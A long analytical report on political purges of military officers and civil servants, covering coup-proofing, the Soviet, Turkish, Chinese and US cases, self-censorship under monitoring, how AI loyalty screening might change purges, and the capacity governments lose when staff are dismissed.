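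The courts have split over the two designations. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one and blocked Trump's ban, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that a restricted model might shut down during a military operation. An army has good reason not to give a supplier that kind of veto, but the concern has little to do with scanning the messages of civilian staff. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case and predicts that the court will probably agree.

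Anthropic kept its terms, by its own estimate at a cost of billions of dollars in lost business, but it could not stop the government from turning to another supplier. Its rival OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

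Only the supplier can enforce such terms in practice. Anthropic can warn a customer, slow its access or cut it off, and customers who break OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) may also lose access. But the company must first notice the misuse, which is difficult if a government runs the model on closed networks, and impossible if the government has downloaded an open model from someone else. Ellen could report the ministry to the supplier, but she probably could not sue over the breach because she has no contract with the supplier.

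## Purges of military officers and their cost in war

A ruler has more to fear from his officers than from other officials, but needs them to win wars. Most measures that make a coup harder also make an army fight worse, and a purge is the most drastic of them.

### Coup-proofing

Coup-proofing means the measures a ruler takes to stop the armed forces from seizing power. The ruler can purge the officer corps, promote officers for loyalty, or move commanders around so often that their troops never become attached to them. He can also build up a rival force, such as a presidential guard, and place political officers in each unit who report to him separately.

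Measures that protect a ruler from coups make it hard for officers to act together without his permission, which they need to do to win a battle. A brigade that needs approval from the capital to move is unlikely to march on the palace, but it will also miss a gap in the enemy's line. A commander who changes posts every year barely knows his staff. Some rulers also withhold training, or keep information in separate channels so that plotters cannot find each other. According to a summary of the research from Dartmouth, this makes it harder for units to coordinate and to fight as a combined force of infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft.

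In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge groups such practices into promotions, training, command and information management. She argues that regimes facing a serious coup threat tend to handle all four in ways that keep their armies from fighting as well as they could. In one of her cases, Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s, Saddam Hussein at first promoted officers for political reliability and kept decisions in Baghdad. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he let selected units train together on a large scale and gave their commanders more freedom. Those units retook the peninsula in less than two days in April 1988.

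The comparison is useful because the country and the ruler stayed the same. But Iran was exhausted by 1988 and Iraq used chemical weapons, so better command does not fully explain Iraq's victory. In a related article, *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, she argues that regimes choose their practices according to the threat they fear most. A ruler may therefore tolerate a weak army for years and relax his control over it only when he starts losing a war.

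### When rulers purge, and whether it protects them

Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that a dictator waits to purge until his rivals are temporarily unable to organise a coup, rather than purging when he most fears one. He waits because a purge can itself provoke a coup.

Koga tested this idea on military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003. She found that purges became more likely after a successful or failed coup, because the officers who might resist were in disarray. Koga and Sudduth are the same person, so their findings are not independent. Turkey fits the pattern, since the government had suspected the Gülen movement for years but removed its supposed members from the armed forces in large numbers only after the coup attempt failed.

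Data on 289 members of 32 ruling bodies between 1948 and 2000 support the view that a dictator who took power in a coup tends to purge the people who helped him, since they have shown that they will overthrow a leader. He is more reluctant to purge those who command armed forces, because he needs them against outside threats.

It is less clear whether purges keep rulers in office. The political scientists Malcolm Easton and Randolph Siverson found in 2018 that leaders who purged after surviving a coup attempt lasted longer than those who did not. But across authoritarian regimes between 1950 and 2004, purges of the elite were associated with a higher risk of a coup. Both findings could be true if purges help rulers who have just beaten their opponents but endanger those who have not. The leaders who purged after a failed coup may also have been stronger to begin with and would have lasted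 longer anyway.

Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) suggest that removing powerful officers may also discourage unrest outside the army by showing that the regime can identify and remove its enemies.

### The Soviet purge of 1937–38

In June 1937 a Soviet court convicted Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the Red Army's leading thinker on modern war, and seven other commanders on false charges of treason. They were shot within hours. By the end of 1938 the purge had removed three of the five marshals, 13 of the 15 army commanders and 50 of the 57 corps commanders.

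Further down, the losses were smaller than historians once believed. Some older accounts held that up to half of all officers had disappeared. The army's own personnel report of 1940, which left out the air force, gives much lower figures:

| | 1937 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers discharged | 18,658 | 16,362 |
| Share of all officers | 13.1% | 9.2% |

These totals include men discharged for drunkenness, illness or age. About 9,500 of the 35,000 lost their posts because the police had arrested them. There is no agreed figure for executions, partly because the police arrested other officers after the army had discharged them. About 11,000 of the 35,000 were back in service by 1940, including Konstantin Rokossovsky, who had spent more than two years in prison and later became one of the war's most successful commanders.

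The Red Army then performed badly. About five Soviet soldiers died for each Finnish one in the war of 1939–40, and in 1941 the Germans reached the outskirts of Moscow in under six months. Many historians blame the purge, which removed most of the officers who could command large formations and left the rest believing that independent thinking was dangerous. Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, adds that Hitler saw the collapse of Soviet military leadership as an opportunity when he decided to invade.

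The historian Roger Reese and others put more weight on the army's growth. The percentages in the table imply that the army had about 142,000 officers in 1937 and 178,000 in 1938, so it gained officers even during the purge. The Red Army then more than tripled in size by June 1941, and it would have been desperately short of trained officers even without a purge. Stalin also ignored repeated warnings of the German attack. Soviet forces under Georgy Zhukov crushed a Japanese army in Mongolia in August 1939, which they could hardly have done if the purge had ruined every command.

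The purge probably did most of its harm by removing senior officers. An academy can train a lieutenant in a year or two, but a corps commander needs perhaps twenty years of experience, and the army had lost nearly all its corps commanders at once.

Arturas Rozenas, Roya Talibova and Yuri Zhukov used Soviet personnel records from the Second World War to compare soldiers from places that had suffered more and less repression under Stalin. Soldiers from the more repressed places were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to desert or otherwise shirk, but they won fewer medals for personal bravery. The study concerns terror against civilians rather than officers, but it suggests that fear can make soldiers obey without making them take initiative.

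### Turkey's missing pilots

Turkey's first large military decree after the coup attempt, in July 2016, dismissed 149 generals and admirals, more than 40 percent of the total. The air force had good reason to remove the rebel pilots who had bombed parliament, but it dismissed many more, about 300 by press estimates.

Turkey had roughly 240 F-16s and, according to reports at the time, about 0.8 pilots for each, or about 190 in total. Western air forces generally want at least 1.25 pilots per fighter, which would be 300 for a fleet that size. The government tried to bring back pilots who had left for the airlines, and reportedly threatened to revoke the civilian licences of about 330 of them if they refused.

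The air force could still fight. In January 2018 the Turkish military said 72 aircraft had taken part in the opening strikes of an offensive in northern Syria. But one large raid is easier to staff than months of continuous flying, and Turkey relied heavily on armed drones in its 2020 campaign in Syria. There is no public figure for when the number of pilots recovered. The navy may have lost some of its ablest people by using a scoring card that penalised officers for good grades and posts abroad, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

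### China's high command

Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). He has removed almost everyone he chose for it in 2022.

| General appointed to the CMC in 2022 | Main role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from 2023 | Expelled from the party, June 2024 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled, October 2025 |
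| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Expelled, October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Expelled, September 2026 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Expelled, September 2026 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice-chairman since October 2025 |

The purge began in July 2023 with the commanders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles. On 29 October 2026 the party promoted Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the commission, to its Politburo, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026) reported that the same meeting confirmed a record 33 expulsions of senior figures. Not all of them were officers. Five of the commission's seven seats are still empty. New generals have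 taken over some important commands, but CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found in August that acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts.

CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (2026), a collection of essays from a Washington think tank, counts 101 senior officers purged or possibly purged since 2022. They held about 52 percent of the army's 176 leading positions. Of these cases, 36 are official, and the other 65 officers are listed because they missed meetings they should have attended. The official cases alone would account for about a fifth of the positions.

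The official reasons for purging Zhang Youxia and Liu were both financial and political. CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026) reported that state media said their cases involved "exceptionally large sums of money". The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported that the army's newspaper also accused them of undermining the party's absolute leadership over the military.

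Experts disagree about the motive. Wuthnow, of the US National Defense University, studied the careers of 43 officers purged between 2023 and 2025. Only 18 had served with or near He Weidong, and 10 with or near Miao, so a feud between factions could not explain most of the cases. Of the officers purged up to June 2024, 13 of 15 came from the Rocket Force or the department that buys equipment, but 21 of the 25 purged later came from elsewhere. Wuthnow concludes that Xi was mainly trying to get the army ready for war, and that each investigation led to others.

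This is good evidence against a narrow factional purge but weaker evidence for the readiness explanation. A ruler who wants a better army could remove almost any kind of officer, so almost any career data would fit that explanation. Thomas Christensen, a contributor to the CSIS collection, calls the corruption charge a red herring. He argues that the whole PLA has long been corrupt, so corruption cannot explain why Xi chose these generals. He thinks Xi saw Zhang Youxia either as a threat or as too slow in carrying out his orders, which Xi may have regarded as much the same thing.

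The effect on readiness is also in dispute. Bonny Lin points out that in 2024 China launched large exercises within three or four days of Taiwanese statements it disliked. In 2025 its responses took 19 days in April and 12 in December. The command facing Taiwan had no commander for nine months that year, and she judges the April exercise hasty and poorly planned. But politics may have caused the delays. Suyash Desai found that the number of exercises near the Indian border stayed about the same despite the purge there, though he warns that fearful officers may be following scripts and avoiding anything new.

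Replacing the generals will take time because officers usually spend three to five years in a grade before promotion, and by the same count the purge has removed more than a third of those next in line for the major commands. Wuthnow expects the younger generation to be better educated and possibly more dangerous to China's neighbours in the 2030s. He and Christensen worry that the new generals will be less willing to tell Xi that a war would go badly.

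The purge has probably made a full invasion of Taiwan harder for the next few years. There is much less reason to think it has weakened China's ability to carry out a blockade or smaller operations.

### Removals of senior American officers

In February 2025 President Trump fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Charles Brown, without giving a specific reason. The same evening, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the head of the Navy and the second-in-command of the Air Force, and said he was replacing the services' top lawyers. By July 2026 at least 20 generals, admirals and civilian defence leaders had been fired or left since Hegseth took office, according to CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired* (2026).

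Hegseth is also abolishing posts. In September 2026 he confirmed that the services would cut about 160 of their roughly 800 positions for generals and admirals, or 20 percent, by 1 January 2027. ABC News' *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026) reported that he called the cuts "accountability and long overdue." Some members of Congress called them a purge. The United States was then seven months into a war with Iran.

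The president has clear authority for most of this. He is commander-in-chief, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs serves at his pleasure, and Congress mainly caps the number of generals. Officers have more protection against losing their commissions than against losing their jobs. In peacetime the president generally needs a court-martial to dismiss an officer from the service, and an officer he dismisses in wartime can demand one. But three- and four-star ranks usually go with a particular job, so a general who loses the job normally retires.

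There is fairly good evidence that politics influenced some removals. Before taking office, Hegseth had questioned in a book whether Brown, who is Black, owed his job to his race. He said he did not want military lawyers to be "roadblocks" to the president's orders. In September 2026 he said that generals who "clung to the woke department" no longer worked there (CBS News, *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department"*, 2026). Trump fired General Timothy Haugh, the head of the National Security Agency, in April 2025. The activist Laura Loomer wrote that Haugh had been disloyal and that she had raised the matter with the president.

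These removals fit the definition of a purge better than the cut of 160 posts does. A government can reasonably think it has too many generals, and it may abolish a post by leaving it unfilled when its holder retires. The cut would look more political if officers whom Hegseth considers "woke" lost their posts more often than others of the same rank, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It is too early to say how much the removals have hurt the US effort in the war with Iran, because munitions shortages and political decisions have also affected the war's course.

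### What AI screening would change

There is no public evidence that China or the United States used AI to choose which commanders to remove. AI could in principle make military purges smaller or larger, depending mainly on what the ruler would do without it.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 officers at a base have joined a failed coup, and the ruler cannot tell which. If he dismisses everyone at the base, he loses 900 loyal officers. A program that correctly classifies 90 percent of each group would flag 90 plotters and 90 loyal officers. If he dismissed only those, he would lose a tenth as many loyal officers. A ruler who can read his officers' messages might also have less need for other coup-proofing measures, such as banning joint exercises or, as in the loyalty-competence model, preferring mediocre generals.

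Continuous screening in peacetime would work very differently because each officer would be checked many times. If a program wrongly flagged 1 percent of loyal officers each time it ran, and its mistakes were independent, a yearly check would flag 18 percent of loyal officers at least once in a 20-year career, and a monthly check would flag 91 percent. In practice the program would tend to repeat its mistakes, so it would flag fewer loyal officers, but it would flag them repeatedly.

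An AI program screening for plots might flag unusually useful officers. It would search for officers who contact other units directly, question orders or make plans outside the chain of command, all of which good officers do in wartime. A colonel who knows that calling the neighbouring brigade will raise his suspicion score may wait for headquarters to arrange the call.

The evidence for either outcome is indirect. Turkey's purge, the closest case, points towards longer lists, because the authorities kept finding suspects in the data for years and dismissed far more people than had taken part in the coup attempt. But they used a crude spreadsheet and believed they faced a hidden network, so a better program might have produced a shorter list. Talmadge's work and the Soviet records support the worry about initiative, though neither concerns software. No army is known to have relaxed its coup-proofing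 because it had better surveillance.

If dictators hold back from purges for fear of provoking a coup, as Sudduth's theory suggests, a program that quietly identified the few officers able to organise one would let dictators purge those officers first. They would no longer have to wait for a failed coup.

The ruler would still have to trust whoever ran the program. In Turkey, Rear Admiral Yaycı chose both the criteria and the staff who applied them. In China, the discipline inspectors are the only part of the army's internal control system whose leadership has survived the purge, and Wuthnow warns that they may become a vested interest themselves.

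## Self-censorship and obedience among monitored officials

Officials who believe someone is reading their messages will probably write more carefully, whether or not anyone is. Some will also change how they do their jobs. Both changes can suit a ruler who wants quiet obedience, but they make it harder to learn when a policy is failing or who opposes it.

### Hiding an opinion and changing conduct

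Preference falsification means stating an opinion one does not hold because the true one is dangerous. Anticipatory obedience means doing what one thinks superiors want before they order it. Suppose a tax inspector privately thinks the new finance minister is corrupt. If he applauds the minister's speech but keeps auditing the minister's friends, he has hidden his opinion and still done his job. If he drops the audits because he guesses that would please the minister, he has obeyed in advance. A colleague who sincerely admires the minister might drop them too, without hiding any opinion.

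Officials may obey in advance out of ambition as well as fear. In 1934 Werner Willikens, a senior official in Prussia's agriculture ministry, said that Hitler could hardly order from above everything he intended, and that everyone had a duty to "work towards" him. The historian Ian Kershaw built much of his account of the Nazi state on that phrase. He argued that ambitious officials competed to guess what Hitler wanted, which made policy more extreme.

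### Ten officials and an illegal plan

The economist Timur Kuran used preference falsification to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. He argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so a small rise in visible opposition can lead many of them to oppose it openly at once. *Now out of Never* applies this argument to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people had hidden their hostility so well that they misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising.

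Ten officials in a ministry might all think a plan is illegal but differ in how many colleagues must object before they will. The boldest will object alone, the next needs one other objector, the next needs two, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs all nine. Once the boldest objects, the next does too, and eventually all ten object. If the minister transfers the boldest official before the meeting, the other nine still think the plan is illegal, but none of them objects because each is waiting for someone else to do so first.

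| What changes | Number who object |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| The official who needs nobody else leaves | 0 |
| The official who needs five others leaves | 5 |
| The official who needs nine others leaves | 9 |
| Nobody leaves, but each official needs one more person than before | 0 |

Removing one of the ten at random would leave four or five objecting on average, so the minister gains by knowing whom to remove. He may not need software for that, since the boldest official is probably the one who spoke first last time. The outcome also depends heavily on how many others each official needs before objecting. If two officials would object alone and the most cautious needed eight others, removing one of the bold pair would silence only the official removed.

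### How people react to monitoring

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined whether this put people off reading about terrorism. He counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from January 2012 to August 2014, and fitted separate trends to the months before and after the disclosures. He left out the article on Hamas because it had drawn huge numbers of readers during two conflicts in Gaza. Views of the remaining articles fell at once by just under 25 percent, and their monthly trend changed from growth to decline. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by about 15 percent, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points to attribute to the disclosures.

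The study is fair evidence that some readers stayed away, but it doesn't reliably show how many, and the size of the effect depends a lot on the method. In one analysis, the 30 most sensitive articles lost 26 percent of their views, while articles about domestic security agencies lost 19 percent. After a correction for the way one month's traffic resembles the next, the figures were 25 and 7 percent. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) pointed out that the study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones, though that would explain a slow decline better than a sudden drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably also raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures.

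Workplace experiments show that people respond to monitoring in different ways. A 2002 study by Daniel Nagin and colleagues examined an American company whose telephone fundraisers could earn more by falsely reporting that people had agreed to donate. The company checked some calls, and the researchers varied how much checking the staff seemed to face. Many cheated more when checking looked lax, but a substantial share behaved the same either way. In a 2012 study by Ethan Bernstein, workers at a mobile phone factory in southern China hid useful shortcuts when managers could see what they were doing. Output rose by about 10 to 15 percent on production lines behind curtains. These workers had no political views at stake, but they too found it safer to follow the official procedure when watched.

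Chinese officials seem to have reacted to anti-corruption inspectors in much the same way. Wang (2022), in *Frightened Mandarins*, matched 2,905 visits by provincial inspection teams between 2013 and 2017 with records of more than 545,000 plots that county land offices had proposed for auction. An inspection reduced the area proposed in the following month by about 15 percent. The reduction was 25 to 40 percent when he compared inspected counties with others that had the same recent inspection history.

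Wang's explanation is that officials rely on shortcuts to get their work done, such as borrowing from another project's budget or filling in forms carelessly. Inspectors could punish these even if nobody had profited, so officials found it safer to do less. Inspections also take up staff time. Some of the lost business may have been corrupt, but Wang thinks this explains little of the fall, partly because China introduced land auctions to prevent corruption. However, Chen and Zhong (2017), in *The Economic Impact of China's Anti-Corruption Campaign*, found that inspections reduced the registered capital of new firms by only 0.9 percent, mostly in sectors prone to corruption such as construction. China's leaders evidently believed that officials had become too cautious. In 2015 the premier, Li Keqiang, called inaction by officials another form of corruption.

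### Surveys of American officials

The only evidence for the United States comes from surveys, and the main official one has stopped. OPM cancelled it in August 2025 even though the law requires it, according to Moynihan (2026) in *Federal employees are not ok*. Wagner (2026), in *Congressional Dems demand info on revised workforce survey*, reported in June 2026 that it was still unclear when the next one would take place or what questions it would include.

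The Partnership for Public Service ran its own survey in November and December 2025 and received 11,083 responses from 30 agencies. MeriTalk reported that only 22 percent of respondents said they could report illegal behaviour without fear of retaliation. In the official surveys of the late 2010s, more than 60 percent had said they could.

FedManager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data* notes that the two figures are not directly comparable, and the official survey usually drew about 500,000 responses. Forrester's *Will The New Federal Government Employee Survey Meet Agency Needs?* adds that the link to the new survey was public and that unions helped run it, so unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer. If the true share were still 60 percent, frightened employees would have had to be about five times as likely to respond as the others. That is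 possible when only about one employee in 200 took part, though the most frightened may also have avoided the survey. Fear has probably grown since the 2010s, but the survey cannot show how much, or how many violations staff have kept quiet about.

Some of those who objected have left. OPM has described most of the 2025 departures as voluntary, but many former employees told academic researchers they had felt forced to resign (Newhouse, 2026, *‘Exit survey’ of former feds finds fears of civil service politicization*). *Trauma, Not Dignity* (Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh, 2026) describes Sheri Mecklenburg, a federal prosecutor who resigned and publicly accused her politically appointed boss of pushing a case against protesters over her objections. If the people who resign are those most willing to object, their departure has the same effect as transferring the boldest of the ten officials.

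### What the ruler stops hearing

A dictator can frighten people into silence, but the more they fear him, the less he can tell from their praise whether they support him or are waiting for a chance to overthrow him. The political economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). Wintrobe thought dictators therefore also buy support by paying important groups more than they could earn under anyone else.

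Officials may also withhold bad news or say what they think the ruler wants to hear, in which case the ruler cannot learn much by asking them. At a televised meeting three days before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the head of foreign intelligence, Sergei Naryshkin, hesitated when asked whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions. President Vladimir Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin then said he supported their joining Russia, although Putin had asked only about recognition.

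A ruler can sometimes get information without asking his officials. In *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, Nian (2023) studied a 2009 reform in China that used survey teams, already stationed in 40 percent of counties, to catch county officials who exaggerated economic growth. Nian compared reported growth with growth in night-time light seen from space. In counties with teams, exaggeration fell by an amount equal to 5 percent of reported growth, or half a percentage point for a county claiming 10 percent. But satellite data can't reveal officials' opinions, such as a legal adviser's view that a decree is unlawful.

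*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) points out that authoritarian governments also run secret opinion polls and petition systems. An anonymous staff survey could serve the same purpose inside a ministry. Language models that can identify the author of an unsigned text make promises of anonymity harder to believe, at least for written comments.

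A ruler may accept not knowing what his officials privately think, since their opinions matter little to him from day to day if they all obey. But if Kuran's argument is right, many officials who seem loyal could desert him at once in a crisis.

### Software trained on feigned loyalty

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace extended the dilemma to AI. They argued that machine learning cannot repair data that officials have distorted for political reasons, and that authoritarian governments have few open critics to correct a biased system before its errors reinforce themselves. Farrell later called these arguments "plausibility claims" and pointed to work by the political scientist Eddie Yang as a proper test.

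Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, with a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive posts. AI was less accurate at censoring where there had been more censorship and repression, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). People had learned not to write dangerous things, so the model had few examples to learn from. More posts of the same kind hardly helped, but Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved its accuracy significantly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that foreign posts have limits because people outside China discuss politics in a different language and style.

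This is good evidence about censorship software trained mainly on censored posts. Today's language models are trained on vast amounts of uncensored text, so they can recognise many complaints that such software would miss, but they cannot recognise complaints that nobody wrote.

Self-censorship could make the results of loyalty screening almost useless. Suppose a ministry has 1,000 staff, of whom 200 oppose the minister. Before the staff know about the monitoring, 100 opponents and 40 supporters write something that a program flags as hostile, so 71 percent of the people it flags are opponents. When the staff find out, nine in ten of those opponents stop, but only half of those supporters do, because the rest think they have nothing to fear. The program now flags 10 opponents and 20 supporters, and misses the other 190 opponents.

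The minister could set the program to flag milder remarks, but that would catch more of his supporters. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that this choice leads governments to tighten their systems and then abruptly loosen them, a pattern it calls "threshold whiplash".

Investigators could also look for evidence that officials did not know they were giving. Metadata shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. An official who praises the minister in every email may still phone the minister's sacked predecessor once a week. Older records can be even more useful because people created them before they had reason to pretend. Turkish investigators relied heavily on bank deposits and connection logs from before the coup attempt.

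Call records and old messages can still help the software judge officials who are afraid to speak openly, but they become less useful as screening continues. Once officials learn that phone calls count against them, they stop making them, even if they were only calling a friend. The records can also be misread, since a message from five years ago may show what someone thought of a different government, and an official who phones his old boss may be asking for a job reference.

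### Whether a rumour is enough

The report of AI monitoring at the Environmental Protection Agency remains unconfirmed, but anyone there who heard the warning still had to decide what to write the next day. In the ten-official example, a rumour would silence all ten if it made each official want one more colleague on his side before objecting.

There is some evidence that merely believing in monitoring can change people's behaviour. Penney knew of no one the authorities had punished for reading Wikipedia, and readers could not tell whether anyone was watching a particular page. Nagin's fundraisers responded to the amount of checking they thought they faced. But Snowden's documents described a real programme and dominated the news for weeks, whereas a rumour inside one agency is much easier to dismiss. The fear would probably fade if months passed and nobody got into trouble. One well-known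 firing over a message could revive it, even if a colleague had reported the message and not a program.

A ruler cannot use a rumour of monitoring to decide whom to dismiss. The rumour may even make a real system less effective if he introduces one later, because his opponents will already be careful. He therefore has reason to keep monitoring secret if he wants to identify opponents, and to let people hear about it if he wants to silence them.

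An unconfirmed rumour could probably produce much of the caution in written messages, at least for a few months and at almost no cost. A rumour alone is less likely to change how officials decide cases, since the Chinese officials in Wang's study faced real inspectors who could end their careers. Someone with access to the Environmental Protection Agency's records could help measure the effect by comparing the number of messages and written legal objections before and after the warning with those at an agency where no such rumour spread.

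## Lost government capacity and whether AI can make it good

A ruler who carries out a purge loses the work of the people he dismisses. That loss has sometimes led governments to limit their purges, as when the Americans in Iraq exempted the directors-general needed to run the public payroll. If AI could do the missing work, rulers would have less reason for restraint. As of late 2026, AI can do much of an official's desk work, but no government is known to have replaced a large body of dismissed officials with it.

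### What leaves with the staff

The Energy Department spends nearly $3 billion a year cleaning up Hanford, a badly contaminated site in Washington state that once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Contractors do most of the work under the supervision of federal employees. The Spokesman-Review reported that the number of those employees fell from 305 to 209 in the year to September 2025, largely because of deferred resignation. Each remaining employee oversees an average of about $14 million of spending a year, up from about $10 million.

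The department can advertise for engineers but not for tacit knowledge, which people learn from doing a job and never write down. An experienced supervisor may know which contractor's estimates are always too low, or whom to phone at the state regulator to settle a dispute in an hour. Such knowledge matters a great deal in supervising contractors, because they know more about the work than their client does and gain if nobody checks their invoices. GAO found that new hires at Hanford struggled to make up for what experienced staff had known, according to Weapons Complex Monitor.

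Across the department's whole nuclear cleanup office, 409 people left that year, almost half of them from jobs that GAO lists as mission-critical. The office had a vacancy rate of 45 percent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO: Staffing problems continue to plague DOE-EM* (2026). That figure assumes the office needs 1,515 people, its 2023 estimate. The office now proposes a staff of 950, which would put the vacancy rate at about 12 percent. The lower estimate may be more realistic, but the office made it under a government that wants to shrink its workforce.

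### Dismissed scientists, replaced teachers and favoured governors

Audits cannot show what would have happened without the cuts. Economists have come closer to measuring this in three historical cases.

In April 1933 a Nazi law removed Jews and political opponents from the German civil service, which included university professors. Some science departments lost many people and others none. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used this difference to compare the effect of the dismissals on research with that of wartime bombing. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the decline persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissing the very best scientists did the most harm. In a summary for the LSE, Waldinger warned that science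 now depends more on expensive equipment, so the comparison may not hold today.

Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, studied Brazilian towns where a new party won the mayor's office. Badly run towns are more likely to vote out their mayor, so the researchers compared towns where the ruling party narrowly lost with towns where it narrowly won, as chance largely decides close elections. Test scores in town-run schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower after a change of party. Akhtari and colleagues noted in their 2018 working paper that this drop is about a third of the effect of some of the most successful education reforms.

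New mayors replaced many school staff. One year after the election, the share of headmasters replaced was 28 percentage points higher than in towns where the party stayed in power, and the share of teachers replaced was 11 points higher. Schools in the same towns that the mayor did not control showed no change in staff turnover or scores, which makes a local recession or crime wave an unlikely explanation. Education spending did not fall either. The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, but this explained only part of the drop in scores. Staff also reported less training and less cooperation. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main results with minor differences. The effect may not be the same everywhere, as some evidence suggests that turnover brought better-qualified managers into Brazilian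 health services.

Loyal replacements may not work harder for a ruler. Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, tested something close to this with records of British colonial governors from 1854 to 1966. Until 1930 the minister for the colonies chose governors as he liked. Ministers changed every three years or so, while governors served for six, so the same governor in the same colony might serve first under a stranger and then under a relative or someone from his old school. Governors with such a connection to the minister raised 4 percent less revenue a year, mainly because they gave more tax exemptions to the settler elite, according to Xu's summary in Microeconomic Insights, *The costs of public sector patronage*. The difference disappeared after a 1930 reform gave an independent board oversight of appointments.

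Waldinger's case is the only real purge of the three, but scientists are unusual officials because they work fairly independently and a brilliant one is almost impossible to replace. The Brazilian result probably applies more widely, because it shows a loss even where the government promptly refilled the posts. Xu's governors had little to fear from a minister who was their friend, whereas a loyalist who has just watched his predecessor go to prison might work much harder. Xu's study is therefore weak evidence about purges that rely on terror.

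### American services since 2025

The General Services Administration, which manages about 8,500 government properties, pushed out roughly half of its public buildings staff in 2025 without analysing which skills it needed. Other agencies then did not know whom to contact and had to delay projects (Government Executive, *Severe staffing cuts at GSA are harming agencies across government, watchdog says*, 2026). Housing groups told the Government Accountability Office they had more trouble reaching housing department staff (Newhouse, *HUD's staffing cuts hurt certain housing services, watchdog finds*, 2026). The Social Security Administration lost more than 5,500 employees in the first half of 2025. It then moved hundreds of others to its phone line because it was struggling to meet demand (Government Executive, 2026).

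The Defense Department lost 9.9 percent of its civilian staff in 2025, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). Its contract audit agency repeatedly asked to be exempted from the hiring freeze. In August 2025 it wanted to hire 40 auditors and warned that disrupted audits could lead to financial losses. Department officials also reported some benefits, such as better organisation.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversaw much of the cutting, lost 35 percent of its own staff between December 2024 and March 2026. According to MeriTalk, 57 percent of those who left had at least 11 years' service. OPM's inspector general still counts the losses among the agency's main problems for the 2027 fiscal year (Federal News Network's *OPM staffing losses are still straining agency operations, watchdog finds*, 2026).

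Most of these findings rest on what officials and their clients told auditors, who had no similar agency without cuts for comparison. The auditors may also have missed a good deal, because the average cabinet department's inspector general office has shrunk by 19 percent since the end of 2024 (Newhouse, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*, 2026). The Education Department's inspector general's office reported that layoffs had hindered work Congress requires, and its acting head seems to have lost the position over the report (Newhouse, *Education Department layoffs hindered congressionally mandated activities, inspector general reports*, 2026).

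The job cuts do save money on salaries. OPM estimates that deferred resignations will save $20 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Buyouts Paid $11 Billion for Not Working, Report Says*. GAO put the cost of paying those people while they did not work at $6.7 billion, ABC News reported, so on OPM's figure the programme would pay for itself in about four months. Chris Edwards of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, estimates that all the reductions save $41 billion a year, according to Columbia Gorge News. That is about $160,000 for each job lost. The savings are smaller where agencies have hired contractors to do the same work, and nobody seems to have counted how often this has happened.

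DOGE's larger claim of $110 billion covers contracts, grants and leases, not staff. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that the figure included $1.7 billion for a military health contract that the government never cancelled or reduced.

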